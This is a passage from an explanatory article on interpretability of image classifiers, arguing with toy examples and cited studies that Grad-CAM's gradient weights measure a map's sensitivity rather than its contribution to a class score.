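# Why gradient weights do not identify the most important activation maps

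## Activation maps, class scores and what later layers do to a map

A convolutional neural network is a computer model trained to sort images into classes such as "dog" or "car". Each convolutional layer takes in the image, or the output of the layer before it, and produces a stack of number grids, one for each visual pattern it detects. These grids are called activation maps (many papers say feature maps or channels), and a high number means that the pattern occurs strongly at that position in the image. The remaining layers combine the maps into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

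Explanations of a prediction tend to start from the activation maps, because each map keeps the layout of the image and can be laid over it. But a layer can hold hundreds of maps, so the explanation needs a weight for each. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on heatmaps, which are made by adding up weighted maps, and finds that the methods differ largely in how they calculate the weights. The best-known method, Grad-CAM, uses gradients, which measure how sensitive a class's score is to each map. Whether these weights identify the most important maps depends on what the later layers do to a map and on what "important" means, which is not entirely settled.

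### From pixels to maps

A filter is a small grid of weights that the network acquires in training. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the output at position (i, j) as

Y(i, j) = Σᵤ Σᵥ X(i+u, j+v) · W(u, v) + b

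where X is the image, W the filter and b the bias. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter, so a filter with high values along a curve works as a curve detector, the example in *Learning to Play* (2026).

A filter with two rows of −1, 1 and a bias of zero detects vertical edges of one orientation. It outputs 2 over a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right (two rows of 0, 1), 0 over a uniformly bright patch, and −2 over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right.

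The network then passes each result through an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, x), leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative numbers into zero. In the edge example, the 2 stays and the −2 becomes 0, the same value the blank patch produced. *Logical Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a positive output gives the degree to which a feature is present, while a zero shows only that it is absent, not to what degree.

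Deeper layers work the same way, except that their input is the whole stack of maps from the layer before. Each filter has a separate slice of weights for every incoming map and adds the results from all the slices into one number per position. This lets filters combine simple patterns into complex ones. *Zoom In*, a study of individual connections inside an image classifier, describes a car detector built from wheel and window detectors. A later layer also weights its incoming maps unequally, and the same map can have a large weight in one filter and a negative weight in another.

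### From maps to a class score

Between convolutional layers, pooling layers shrink the maps by replacing each small neighbourhood with its maximum or its mean. After the last convolutional layer the network has to turn what remains into one number per class. The simplest arrangement takes the average of each map, which *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) writes as F, and computes the number for a class as a weighted sum:

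S = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + …

with a separate set of weights for every class. Other networks put much more machinery in this place. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, worked with a variant of VGG16, a widely used classifier, in which the last convolutional layer yields 256 maps of 14 by 14 positions. That makes 50,176 numbers, which feed 4,096 units in a fully connected layer (a layer where every unit has a weight for every incoming number) on the way to 1,000 classes. This second part of the network, they point out, matters as much for the prediction as the convolutional part, and someone who reads only the activation values leaves it out of account.

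The number S is the class score, or logit. To obtain probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) states as

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

where the z's are the class scores. Suppose there are only two classes, "dog" with a score of 12.8 and "wolf" with 10.8. Softmax gives about 88% and 12%. Add 5 to both scores and the probabilities stay exactly as they were, because only the differences between scores count. A map can therefore do a great deal for the dog score and nothing for the choice between dog and wolf, if it raises both by the same amount. Usage of the term varies: Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020), in *CNN Explainer*, a teaching tool for beginners, use "class score" for the value after softmax. Below, the term means the raw number before it.

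### What later layers can do to a map

A gradient is a collection of slopes, one for each input of a function. The slope for input xᵢ measures how much the function f changes, relative to a tiny change in xᵢ alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that if xᵢ grows by a small amount δ, f grows by about δ times the slope. The textbook discusses pixels, but the same holds for a number in an activation map. If the slope of the class score with respect to that number is 3, raising the number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. The approximation may not hold for a large change unless the function is a straight line.

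Later layers multiply a map by their weights, so a weight of 8 amplifies it and a weight of 0.1 suppresses it. Over several layers, the weights multiply along each path from the map to the class score, so weights of 4 and 2 on the same path amplify the map eightfold. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, for fully connected layers with ReLUs, the slope of the class score with respect to the map is the sum of these products over every path whose ReLUs are all active. If a map has two active paths, with products of 8 and −8, they cancel and the map has no effect on the score, however strong it is.

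When a map has a negative weight, more of its pattern means a lower class score. Real networks appear to use negative weights routinely. According to a reader's summary of *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, small curves that bend the same way as a larger curve boost the larger curve's detector in the next layer, and small curves that bend the opposite way inhibit it.

A ReLU can also block a map. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. Even an input of 9 becomes −1 after the bias is added, so the ReLU outputs 0. The ReLU is inactive, with a slope of zero, and changing the input has no effect as long as it stays below 10. In a real network, the same ReLU receives the sum of many maps, so whether one map gets through may depend on the others. If a second map added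 2, the total would rise from −1 to 1, and both maps would contribute to the output.

Finally, later layers can cap a map's effect on the class score. The score rises with the map up to some level and then stays flat, which is called saturation. ReLUs alone can produce this. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) makes the same point about units inside a network, where the output can depend crucially on a unit even though the gradient with respect to that unit is close to zero.

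Saturation occurs in a real network as well as in toy functions. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tested for it in Inception, a large image classifier, by scaling each image's pixels from black up towards their true brightness. For most images, the output had already saturated at about a fifth of full brightness. The activations of intermediate layers levelled off too, so the saturation was not due only to softmax, which flattens large scores. The paper hypothesizes that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features well. If so, gradients would be least informative about the features the network has learned best. Because the experiment scaled whole images, it shows that saturation is common but not which maps it affects.

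### The four-map example

A very small network is enough to hold these effects side by side. It has four activation maps, a, b, c and d, and one number stands for each map. (In a real network that number might be the map's average or its peak, and the choice can matter. *Visualizing key features in X-ray images of epoxy resins* (2020) warns that one isolated strong value can make a map look representative when it is not.) The class score is

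score = 0.1a + 3b + 5·min(c, 1) + 8d

where min(c, 1) means c or 1, whichever is smaller. For one particular image the maps have these values:

| Map | Value | What the later layers do | Term in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | suppress it (weight 0.1) | 1 |
| b | 2 | amplify it (weight 3) | 6 |
| c | 3 | cap it at 1, then multiply by 5 | 5 |
| d | 0.1 | amplify it (weight 8) | 0.8 |

The score is 1 + 6 + 5 + 0.8 = 12.8.

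Ordinary network layers can compute the term for c, because min(c, 1) equals c − ReLU(c − 1). For c = 3 that is 3 − 2 = 1, and for c = 0.4 it is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. A map that has been through a ReLU is never negative, so a second ReLU leaves c unchanged. The next layer can then produce the term with a weight of 5 on ReLU(c) and a weight of −5 on ReLU(c − 1). At c = 3 these contribute 15 and −10, for a total of 5. If c increases slightly, the changes in the two contributions cancel and the total stays at 5.

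The example is simpler than a real classifier because its terms do not interact, so the reader can see what each map adds to the score. In a deep network, shared ReLUs combine the maps, and splitting the score into one term per map requires choosing a method.

### Three meanings of "most important"

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, states that there is no single way to define an important feature. People use "important" in at least three senses when they talk about activation maps.

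They may mean the strongest map, the one with the highest values. Identifying it requires only the second column of the table and no knowledge of the later layers.

They may mean the map to which the class score is most sensitive. This is the map with the steepest slope, so changing it by a small fixed amount would change the score more than the same change to any other map. These slopes describe how the network behaves only for inputs close to this image.

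The most important map can also mean the one whose presence accounts for the largest share of the score. Measuring that share requires a baseline, a state that counts as the map's absence, and the result depends on which baseline is chosen. With a baseline of zero, map c contributes 5, since min(0, 1) is 0. If c averages 2 over ordinary images and that average is the baseline, c contributes nothing, because min(2, 1) and min(3, 1) are both 1. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. They use an all-zero image for handwritten digits on a black background. For DNA sequences, they use the expected frequencies of the four letters or shuffled versions of the sequence.

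Sensitivity and contribution have different units. According to the geoscience study, sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. The study also gives an example where the two differ, a function with slope cos 0 = 1 in its first input and −sin 0 = 0 in its second. The output is sensitive only to the first input. But the simplest function with those slopes, sin x₁ + cos x₂, equals 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, and all of that value comes from the cosine term. In practice too, according to *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), the features with high local sensitivity often differ from those a model relies on to classify correctly.

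The terms for these two notions can mislead newcomers. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls them local and global attribution, but "global" still refers to a single input compared with a baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the name Sensitivity for a requirement about contribution. If an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the prediction also differs, that feature must receive some credit. Gradients fail this requirement wherever the function is flat.

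Which meaning of "important" matters depends on the question. Someone who audits a classifier for spurious cues wants to know, as Eshghi and colleagues put it, whether the model relied on a background shortcut. If a network labels a picture "cow" and one of its maps detects grass, the auditor asks how much the grass contributed to the cow score. The auditor may also ask whether the label would survive slight changes to the picture, which is a question about sensitivity.

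Engineers who prune networks, deleting maps to make a model smaller and faster, need to know how permanently removing a map affects accuracy over thousands of images. A map's contribution to one image is of limited use to them, and its slope on that image is even less useful. Researchers who try to name the features behind a decision, as in *Zoom In*, often start with the strongest maps because strong responses are easy to see and label. But saying that the network answered "car" because of its wheel detector is a claim about contribution, which a bright map over the wheels does not establish.

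## The view that the strongest map matters most

The simplest way to rank activation maps is by their own values, highest first. Researchers often rely on this view. To learn what a filter does, they usually look at the images that activate it most, and one heatmap method, Eigen-CAM, uses only activations.

### The case for activation strength

A high value in an activation map means that the filter detected its pattern, and later layers can only use what reaches them. If a map is zero everywhere, removing it by setting it to zero changes nothing, whatever weights follow. So a map must be active somewhere to matter, at least against a baseline of zero. Activations also require no extra computation, because the network already calculates them to produce its answer. Ranking maps by activation therefore doesn't require choosing a class, calculating gradients or switching maps off one at a time.

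Sometimes the strongest maps do matter most. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) studied VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For the cat and dog classes, they computed each filter's average activation in a late layer on images of the class, and the size of the gradient of the class score with respect to the filter's map. The filters with the largest activations also had the largest gradients. They reason that a filter with both a large activation and a large gradient must add a lot to the score, and they call the chain of such filters the "critical path" for the class.

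They then kept only 52 of the 512 filters in each of the last six convolutional layers, deleted the rest without retraining, and used the reduced network to tell one class from the other nine. On average, it accepted 98.6% of the images that belonged to the class and 11.0% of those that did not. That is impressive for a tenth of the filters, but if all ten classes are equally common, about half of the images the network accepts will be from the other nine classes, because those classes make up nine-tenths of the images.

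The experiment gives activation strength less support than it first appears to. Yu and colleagues did not test activation alone, because they chose the filters by the product of activation and gradient. They also averaged over whole classes, which identifies the filters that respond to cats in general, not the ones that decided how a particular cat picture was classified. The setting also favoured activation strength. With only ten classes, most filters in the late layers responded mainly to one class, and a filter that specializes in cats will probably have both a high activation on cats and a large weight in the cat score. A network with a thousand classes has to share each filter among more classes.

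### Eigen-CAM

Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, turned activations into a heatmap without using the class score at all. Write the output of the last convolutional layer as a table O, with one row per position and one column per map. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a table, gives

O = UΣVᵀ

The first column of V, V₁, holds one weight for each map. The heatmap, O·V₁, is the weighted sum of the maps at every position. Among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, V₁ produces the heatmap with the largest sum of squares. It therefore gives larger weights to maps with high values, especially those that are high in the same places as other maps.

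The four-map example has only one position, so the weights are proportional to the activations: 0.94 for a, 0.19 for b, 0.28 for c and 0.01 for d. Map a contributes 9.4 of the heatmap's total of 10.6. The calculation does not use the later layers.

Muhammad and Yeasin left gradients out on purpose. They argue that gradient-based methods implicitly assume a correct classification, while a network may detect the right features and still misclassify the image. They also consider gradients noisy. To test their method, Eigen-CAM, they drew a box around the bright part of each heatmap and compared it with the object's true location, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for image classifiers. With VGG16, the error rate was 47.67% for Eigen-CAM and 56.51% for Grad-CAM. With AlexNet, an older classifier, the rates were 53.02% and 71.16%. On ResNet-101, however, Eigen-CAM's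 error rate was 55.26%, higher than the 48.34% for the original CAM method, which takes its weights from the class score. The comparison is uneven because the figures for the other methods cover only correctly classified images.

A bigger problem is that the test measures whether a heatmap covers the object, not whether the network used the object. In one of the paper's examples, VGG16 labelled a picture "dogsled" with a probability of 0.543 and gave "collie" 0.133. Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie, and Muhammad and Yeasin count this as a success. It is a success if the goal is to find the dog, but the heatmap doesn't explain why the network answered "dogsled", because it would be the same for any answer.

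They also altered images very slightly so that VGG16 labelled them differently. The Eigen-CAM heatmaps stayed almost identical, so they infer that the alteration acted mainly on the fully connected layers. If so, Eigen-CAM ignores the part of the network that caused the new label. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) states that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

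### Whether networks discard what they do not need

Eigen-CAM could still work as an explanation if networks discarded irrelevant features, since any strong feature in the last layer would then be relevant. Muhammad and Yeasin assume this when they write that training preserves the relevant features and smooths out the others.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested something close to this assumption. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random noise and trained a network on these images. The patch contained no information about the class, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. Yet the gradient of the class score was not zero on the patch. At least one unit at the corresponding place must therefore have been active in every layer, because a pixel in a ReLU network otherwise has zero gradient.

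In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues separated the object from the background in 100 correctly classified images, ten per class. They blanked out activations inside the network, either on the object or on the background, and measured how far the correct class's score stayed ahead of the next-highest score. Blanking out the object reduced the lead more. When they looked at the maps themselves, however, the filters seemed to keep background features about as readily as object features. This last observation matters most here, but it is also the weakest, because they judged it by eye and left the counting to future work.

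### The rescaling argument

Even if a network kept only useful features, that would not show which of them mattered most. In the four-map example, the order by activation, strongest first, is a, c, b, d. Map a is about twice as strong as the others combined, but it contributes only 1 of the 12.8 points in the score.

Anyone can convert a ReLU network into one that pairs strong maps with tiny weights, without changing any of its outputs. This is a reply to the fair objection that the example is contrived and that real networks might not pair them this way.

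Take a filter with weights W and bias b, which computes z = W·x + b before the ReLU. Multiply W and b by a positive number s, and it computes sz instead. Since a ReLU only cuts off negative numbers, ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z), and the activation map A becomes sA. Now divide by s every weight v that the next layer applies to this map. The next layer receives

(v/s) · (sA) = vA

which is what it received before. Every class score stays the same for every image.

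The gradient changes in the opposite direction. Adding 0.01 to the enlarged map has the same effect as adding 0.01/s to the original one, so a slope of g becomes g/s. The product of the two does not change, because sA · g/s = A·g. Here is what happens to map d when s is 1,000:

| | Map a | Map d | Map d, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 8 | 0.008 |
| Activation × gradient | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
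| Points lost if the map is set to zero | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Map d was the weakest of the four and is now the strongest, ten times as strong as a. Its gradient has fallen from the largest to the third largest, ahead only of the saturated map c's, yet the network's output is unchanged. Activation and gradient both depend on a choice of scale that does not affect the output, so neither can measure contribution on its own. Their product has the advantage of not depending on that scale, but it is zero for map c, even though removing that map causes a 5-point drop.

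A defender of activation strength cannot assume that training leaves all the maps on similar scales, even though training does not choose s at random. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) found large differences of scale in a trained MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier. They wanted to store its weights as 8-bit integers, which reduces the computation needed to run a network. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, and all the weights in a layer share one scale. If one channel's weights run from −128 to 128 and another's stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the second channel's weights all become zero. Several layers of MobileNetV2 had this kind of problem, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 72% to 0.12% when the weights were stored this way.

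Nagel and colleagues solved most of the problem by rescaling each channel with its own factor, as above. They first had to replace the network's activation function, which cuts values off at 6, with an ordinary ReLU, because a fixed ceiling breaks the symmetry. Rescaling left accuracy at 71.70% at full precision and raised it from 0.11% to 69.91% at 8 bits.

Dividing a filter and its bias by some factor divides its map by the same factor. The procedure used a different factor for each channel, so it must have changed how strong the maps were relative to one another, yet the network classified just as well as before. This does not directly prove that strong maps owe their strength to arbitrary scaling, since the ranges compared were those of the filters' weights.

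### A map's strongest images

Rescaling multiplies a map by the same number on every image, so it is not evidence against the weaker claim that any given map matters most on the images where it is strongest. People rely on this claim whenever they name a filter after the images that activate it most strongly.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares the images that activate a filter most strongly with those where the filter contributes most to the prediction. It measures contribution by relevance, which starts at the class score and is passed backwards through the network. Each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to each input's value times its weight. In the four-map example, a would receive 1, b 6 and d 0.8. Concept Relevance Propagation does this for one filter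 at a time, so it can show how much relevance passes through that filter and where in the image it ends up. Relevance is an estimate of contribution, and its accuracy depends on the rule for dividing it.

One filter in VGG16 responded most strongly to brightly coloured vehicles, bananas and artichokes. But its relevance was highest for alligators, limousines and crocodiles, apparently because the network used it to recognize the coarse pattern of reptile scales. On the alligator picture where its relevance peaked, the filter ranked second in its layer, with 5.1% of the total relevance. On the image that activated it most, an ambulance, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

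Achtibat and colleagues picked this filter as an illustration, but they also compared the two sets of top images throughout VGG16. When they summed each map's values, the average overlap was below 0.3, where 1 would mean identical sets. Some of this difference is unimportant, particularly in early layers, where thousands of images may contain the same red stripe and the two sets can include different ones.

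The definition of "strongest" also matters. One filter was relevant mainly for scuba divers and for corals and other sea life. The images with the highest sum over its map were sea scenes, but those with the highest single value in the map mostly showed the legs of long-haired dogs.

Activation isn't specific to a class either. Four filters in another version of VGG16 all responded to buttons and keys, often in similar parts of the image. For a remote control, the two filters that detect round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class, one that detects keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. The fourth filter was active on the remote control but apparently played no part in the prediction, although it was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Such filters seem to be common. When Achtibat and colleagues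 switched off the filters of a VGG16 layer in order of relevance, a large share had no impact on individual predictions.

The weaker claim has some support, though. For one strongly active unit in a ResNet, a widely used type of classifier, activation and relevance had a correlation of 0.547 across images. The same researchers found a correlation of only 0.111 between the average activation and average relevance of the positions within one map.

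In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of error) changed on every image in the ImageNet validation set. For each channel, they then sorted the images by activation and measured how much of the channel's total effect came from the images with the highest activations. If the effect did not depend on activation, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of it.

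| Images, by activation | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.52% | 0.32% | 2.01% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% | 12.42% | 39.38% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% | 55.23% | 84.55% |

A strong activation makes an effect more likely, particularly late in the network. The top tenth of images had about three times its proportional share of the effect, but more than two thirds of a typical channel's effect came from the other nine tenths. The 100 strongest images, about as many as some methods for labelling filters examine, accounted for only 1.52% of the effect. One channel in the last group responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so someone who looked only at the top images would call it a snow detector and miss its response to dogs.

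### Massive activations in language models

Language models provide an extreme case. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Each place in the list is roughly equivalent to a map in an image classifier. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a very few of these numbers can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In the LLaMA2-7B model, they appear in just two places in the list, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values stay largely the same whatever the text is about.

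Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, removed them from a wide range of models. They counted an activation as massive if it was above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. At the layer where these values first appeared, they replaced them either with zero or with their average over other texts. They then measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the next token well. These are some of the results on Wikipedia text:

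| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

Setting the massive activations to zero ruined LLaMA-2-7B's performance but barely affected Falcon-2-11B's, even though both models' activations met the same definition of "massive". Owen and colleagues looked for a sign that would distinguish the cases where zeroing does harm from those where it doesn't, and found no clear one. An activation's enormous size is therefore a poor guide even to whether the model needs it.

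The last column raises a different difficulty, because replacing the values with their average barely affected any of these four models, including the one that collapsed without them. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as bias terms, constants that the model adds regardless of its input. LLaMA-2-7B cannot run properly without these constants, but they explain almost nothing about why it continued one text differently from another. As with map c, their contribution is large when measured against a baseline of zero but can vanish when measured against an average.

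The size seems to come mostly from the model's weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single channel at the input to one block of the network controls whether massive activations appear, and that its position is fixed for each model. When that channel's value is extreme enough, the block's output reduces to a mixture of a few columns of its weight matrix, which already have the shape of the massive activations.

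## The view that the gradient gives each map its weight

A map's activation does not show how later layers use it, so the obvious correction is to weight each map by that use. In one simple kind of network, the last layer contains these weights. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other networks by using gradients as the weights.

### CAM, where the weights are exact

Zhou and colleagues introduced Class Activation Mapping (CAM) in 2016 for networks with the simplest final stage, where the class score is S = Σₖ wₖFₖ, the weighted sum of the maps' averages. Write Aᵏᵢⱼ for the value of map k at position (i, j) and Z for the number of positions. Adding up the maps before averaging gives

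S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

The part in brackets is CAM's heatmap. Its average over all positions equals the class score (apart from any constant bias), so the heatmap fully divides the score among the positions. The score is also linear in every map, so setting map k to zero lowers the score by exactly wₖFₖ. This product is therefore the map's contribution relative to a baseline of zero.

Even here, the weight alone is not the contribution, because it has to be multiplied by the map's average.

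CAM only works on networks without most of the later layers. To use it on VGG16, researchers must replace the fully connected layers and retrain, which raises the classification error on ImageNet from 30.38% to 33.40%. The heatmap then explains the new network, not the original one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) set out to remove this restriction in *Grad-CAM*.

### From CAM's weights to gradients

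Suppose one value Aᵏᵢⱼ in a CAM network grows by a small amount δ. The map's average grows by δ/Z and the class score by wₖδ/Z, so the slope is

∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ = wₖ/Z

at every position. Averaging the slopes over the map gives wₖ/Z, which is CAM's weight up to a constant. The constant is the same for every map and disappears when the heatmap is rescaled for display.

A gradient exists in any network whose score is differentiable, however many layers follow the maps. Grad-CAM therefore defines the weight of map k as the average slope

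αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

and the heatmap as

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The ReLU removes positions with a negative total, which probably belong to other classes. The calculation takes one forward pass and one partial backward pass, from the score to the chosen layer. Selvaraju and colleagues normally chose the last convolutional layer because earlier layers gave progressively worse heatmaps.

GoogLeNet already ends in averaging and a linear layer, so it can be used to check the derivation. In the 2019 version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues reported that CAM and Grad-CAM located objects with identical error rates on this network, 60.09% for the top prediction and 49.34% when five predictions were allowed.

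### What the gradient adds up

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a "partial linearization" of the network after the maps. The gradient replaces the later layers with the straight-line function that has the same slope as they do at this particular image. For fully connected layers with ReLUs, the slope is the sum over active paths that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived, so the weight is

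αₖ = (1/Z) Σ (over positions) Σ (over active paths) product of the weights on the path

A path runs from one position in the map, through one unit in each hidden layer, to the class score. Here is a network with one hidden layer of three units, seen from a single position in a map:

| Hidden unit | Weight from the map | State of the ReLU | Weight to the score | Added to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
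| 1 | 3 | active | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | active | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | 5 | inactive | 7 | 0 |

The slope is 6 − 4 + 0 = 2. The path through unit 1 amplifies the map, the path through unit 2 turns it into evidence against the class, and the path through unit 3 is blocked. A network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units each would have about 16.8 million paths from each position. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, adds up the paths' contributions without listing the paths, by working backwards from the score one layer at a time.

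The gradient weight improves on activation strength because it accounts for amplification, suppression and blocking. But the sum holds only while every ReLU stays in its current state. Suppose the total input to unit 3 is −1. If the map's value rises by more than 0.2, the unit becomes active and the slope jumps from 2 to 37. Removing a whole map is a much larger change, so the slope at the original image may predict its effect poorly. Averaging over positions loses more information whenever the slopes differ across the map, which they don't in CAM.

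### The evidence for Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues ran the same kind of box test on ImageNet photographs that the Eigen-CAM paper later used. They drew each box around the largest connected region above 15% of the heatmap's maximum. With VGG16, the error rate was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 61.12% for a method based on the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels.

This is weak evidence that the weights are right. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class score, later reported a lower error rate with the same network. In the appendix to the 2016 version, replacing every gradient with its absolute value, which treats evidence against a class as evidence for it, lowered the error slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test does not fully measure whether a heatmap distinguishes between classes.

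In a second experiment, which is closer to the question of importance, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one at a time and recorded how much the class score changed. They compared the result with the heatmap using rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the positions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 images from PASCAL, a collection of photographs that often contain several objects, the correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM, and 0.220 and 0.168 for two other methods. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the other methods, which is fair for this test, but a correlation of 0.254 is low and leaves most of the variation in the order unexplained.

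The most useful evidence comes from a network they trained to tell doctors from nurses. It did well on images from the search engine that had supplied the training data, but its accuracy was only 82% on a test set balanced by gender. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. To correct the bias that the heatmaps had revealed, they added images of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, which raised its accuracy to 90%.

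All of these results concern heatmaps, and a heatmap can be good even if the weights of the individual maps are wrong. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 maps of 14 by 14 positions, so 512 weights determine the heatmap's 196 values. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore produce the same heatmap, and even a perfect match with the patch experiment could not show which maps mattered.

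### Ranking maps by weight alone

Selvaraju and colleagues nevertheless use the weights on their own as a measure of importance. In the 2019 version, they select the "neurons" of the last convolutional layer, which correspond to its activation maps, with the five highest and five lowest values of αₖ. They use an existing method to name the pattern each neuron detects, and the names serve as an explanation in words. They take a large positive weight to mean that the pattern's presence raises the class score, and a large negative weight to mean that its absence raises the score.

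For an image that a scene classifier labelled "bookstore", the highest weights belonged to detectors of things like books and shelves, and the lowest to detectors of sky, road, water and cars. These names make sense, but Selvaraju and colleagues note that the last four do not occur in bookstore images. If the sky map is zero everywhere in this image, it contributes nothing relative to a baseline of zero, even though its weight is among the most negative in the layer.

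If the baseline is an average image, which contains some sky, then the missing sky does help the bookstore score. This is a reasonable reading of "absence". But the size of the effect depends on how much sky the average image contains, and αₖ does not take this into account.

The rescaling argument applies to this ranking too. Enlarging a map and shrinking the next layer's weights to match could remove the map from the top five, even though the network's outputs and the heatmap would stay the same.

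In the four-map example, where the class score is 0.1a + 3b + 5·min(c, 1) + 8d, the gradients are easy to read off:

| Map | Activation | Gradient weight | Weight × map | Points lost if the map is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| d | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The maps rank d, b, a, c by weight and b, c, a, d by contribution. Map d has the highest weight but contributes least, and map c has the lowest weight but contributes almost as much as b.

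The weights are correct as measures of sensitivity. The mistake is to read them as contributions.

The heatmap multiplies each weight by its map, which corrects the figure for d from 8 to 0.8 but leaves the figure for c at zero. The heatmap therefore adds up to 7.8, while the score is 12.8, and the missing 5 points all come from c. Methods designed for saturation try to recover such points by comparing the map with a baseline instead of relying on the slope at one place.

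### The class score and the decision

The network's decision depends on how each class's score compares with the others, so a map can raise a class's score while making the network less likely to predict that class.

Suppose a picture has a score of 12.8 for "dog" and 10.8 for "wolf", and that a map detecting fur, with a value of 1, adds 5 points to "dog" and 6 to "wolf". Grad-CAM gives the map a positive weight for "dog" because it raises the dog score. But the map moves the decision towards "wolf". Without it, the scores would be 7.8 and 4.8, so the dog's lead would grow from 2 points to 3, and its probability from 88% to 95%.

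Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat very slightly, so that VGG16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM heatmap for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat, although the probability of that class had fallen to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. They count this as robustness. The tiger cat heatmap may well show correctly what supports the tiger cat score, but it does not explain why the network answered "airliner". The heatmap for "airliner" seemed to highlight the background.

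One way to include the other classes is to differentiate the logarithm of the class's probability. Writing z for the class scores and p for the probabilities after softmax, the slope for a value x in a map is

∂ log p(c) / ∂x = ∂z(c)/∂x − Σᵢ p(i) · ∂z(i)/∂x

The slope of the log-probability is the slope of the class's score minus the probability-weighted average of the slopes of all the scores. For the fur map it is 5 − (0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 6) = −0.12, which has the right sign. Selvaraju and colleagues use the log-probability when they apply Grad-CAM to image captioning, but the class score when they apply it to classification.

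### Before or after softmax

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to the gradient of a single class score. Adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the gradients of the scores in any way. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that these gradients are "meaningless on their own", and cite Grad-CAM among the methods that use them.

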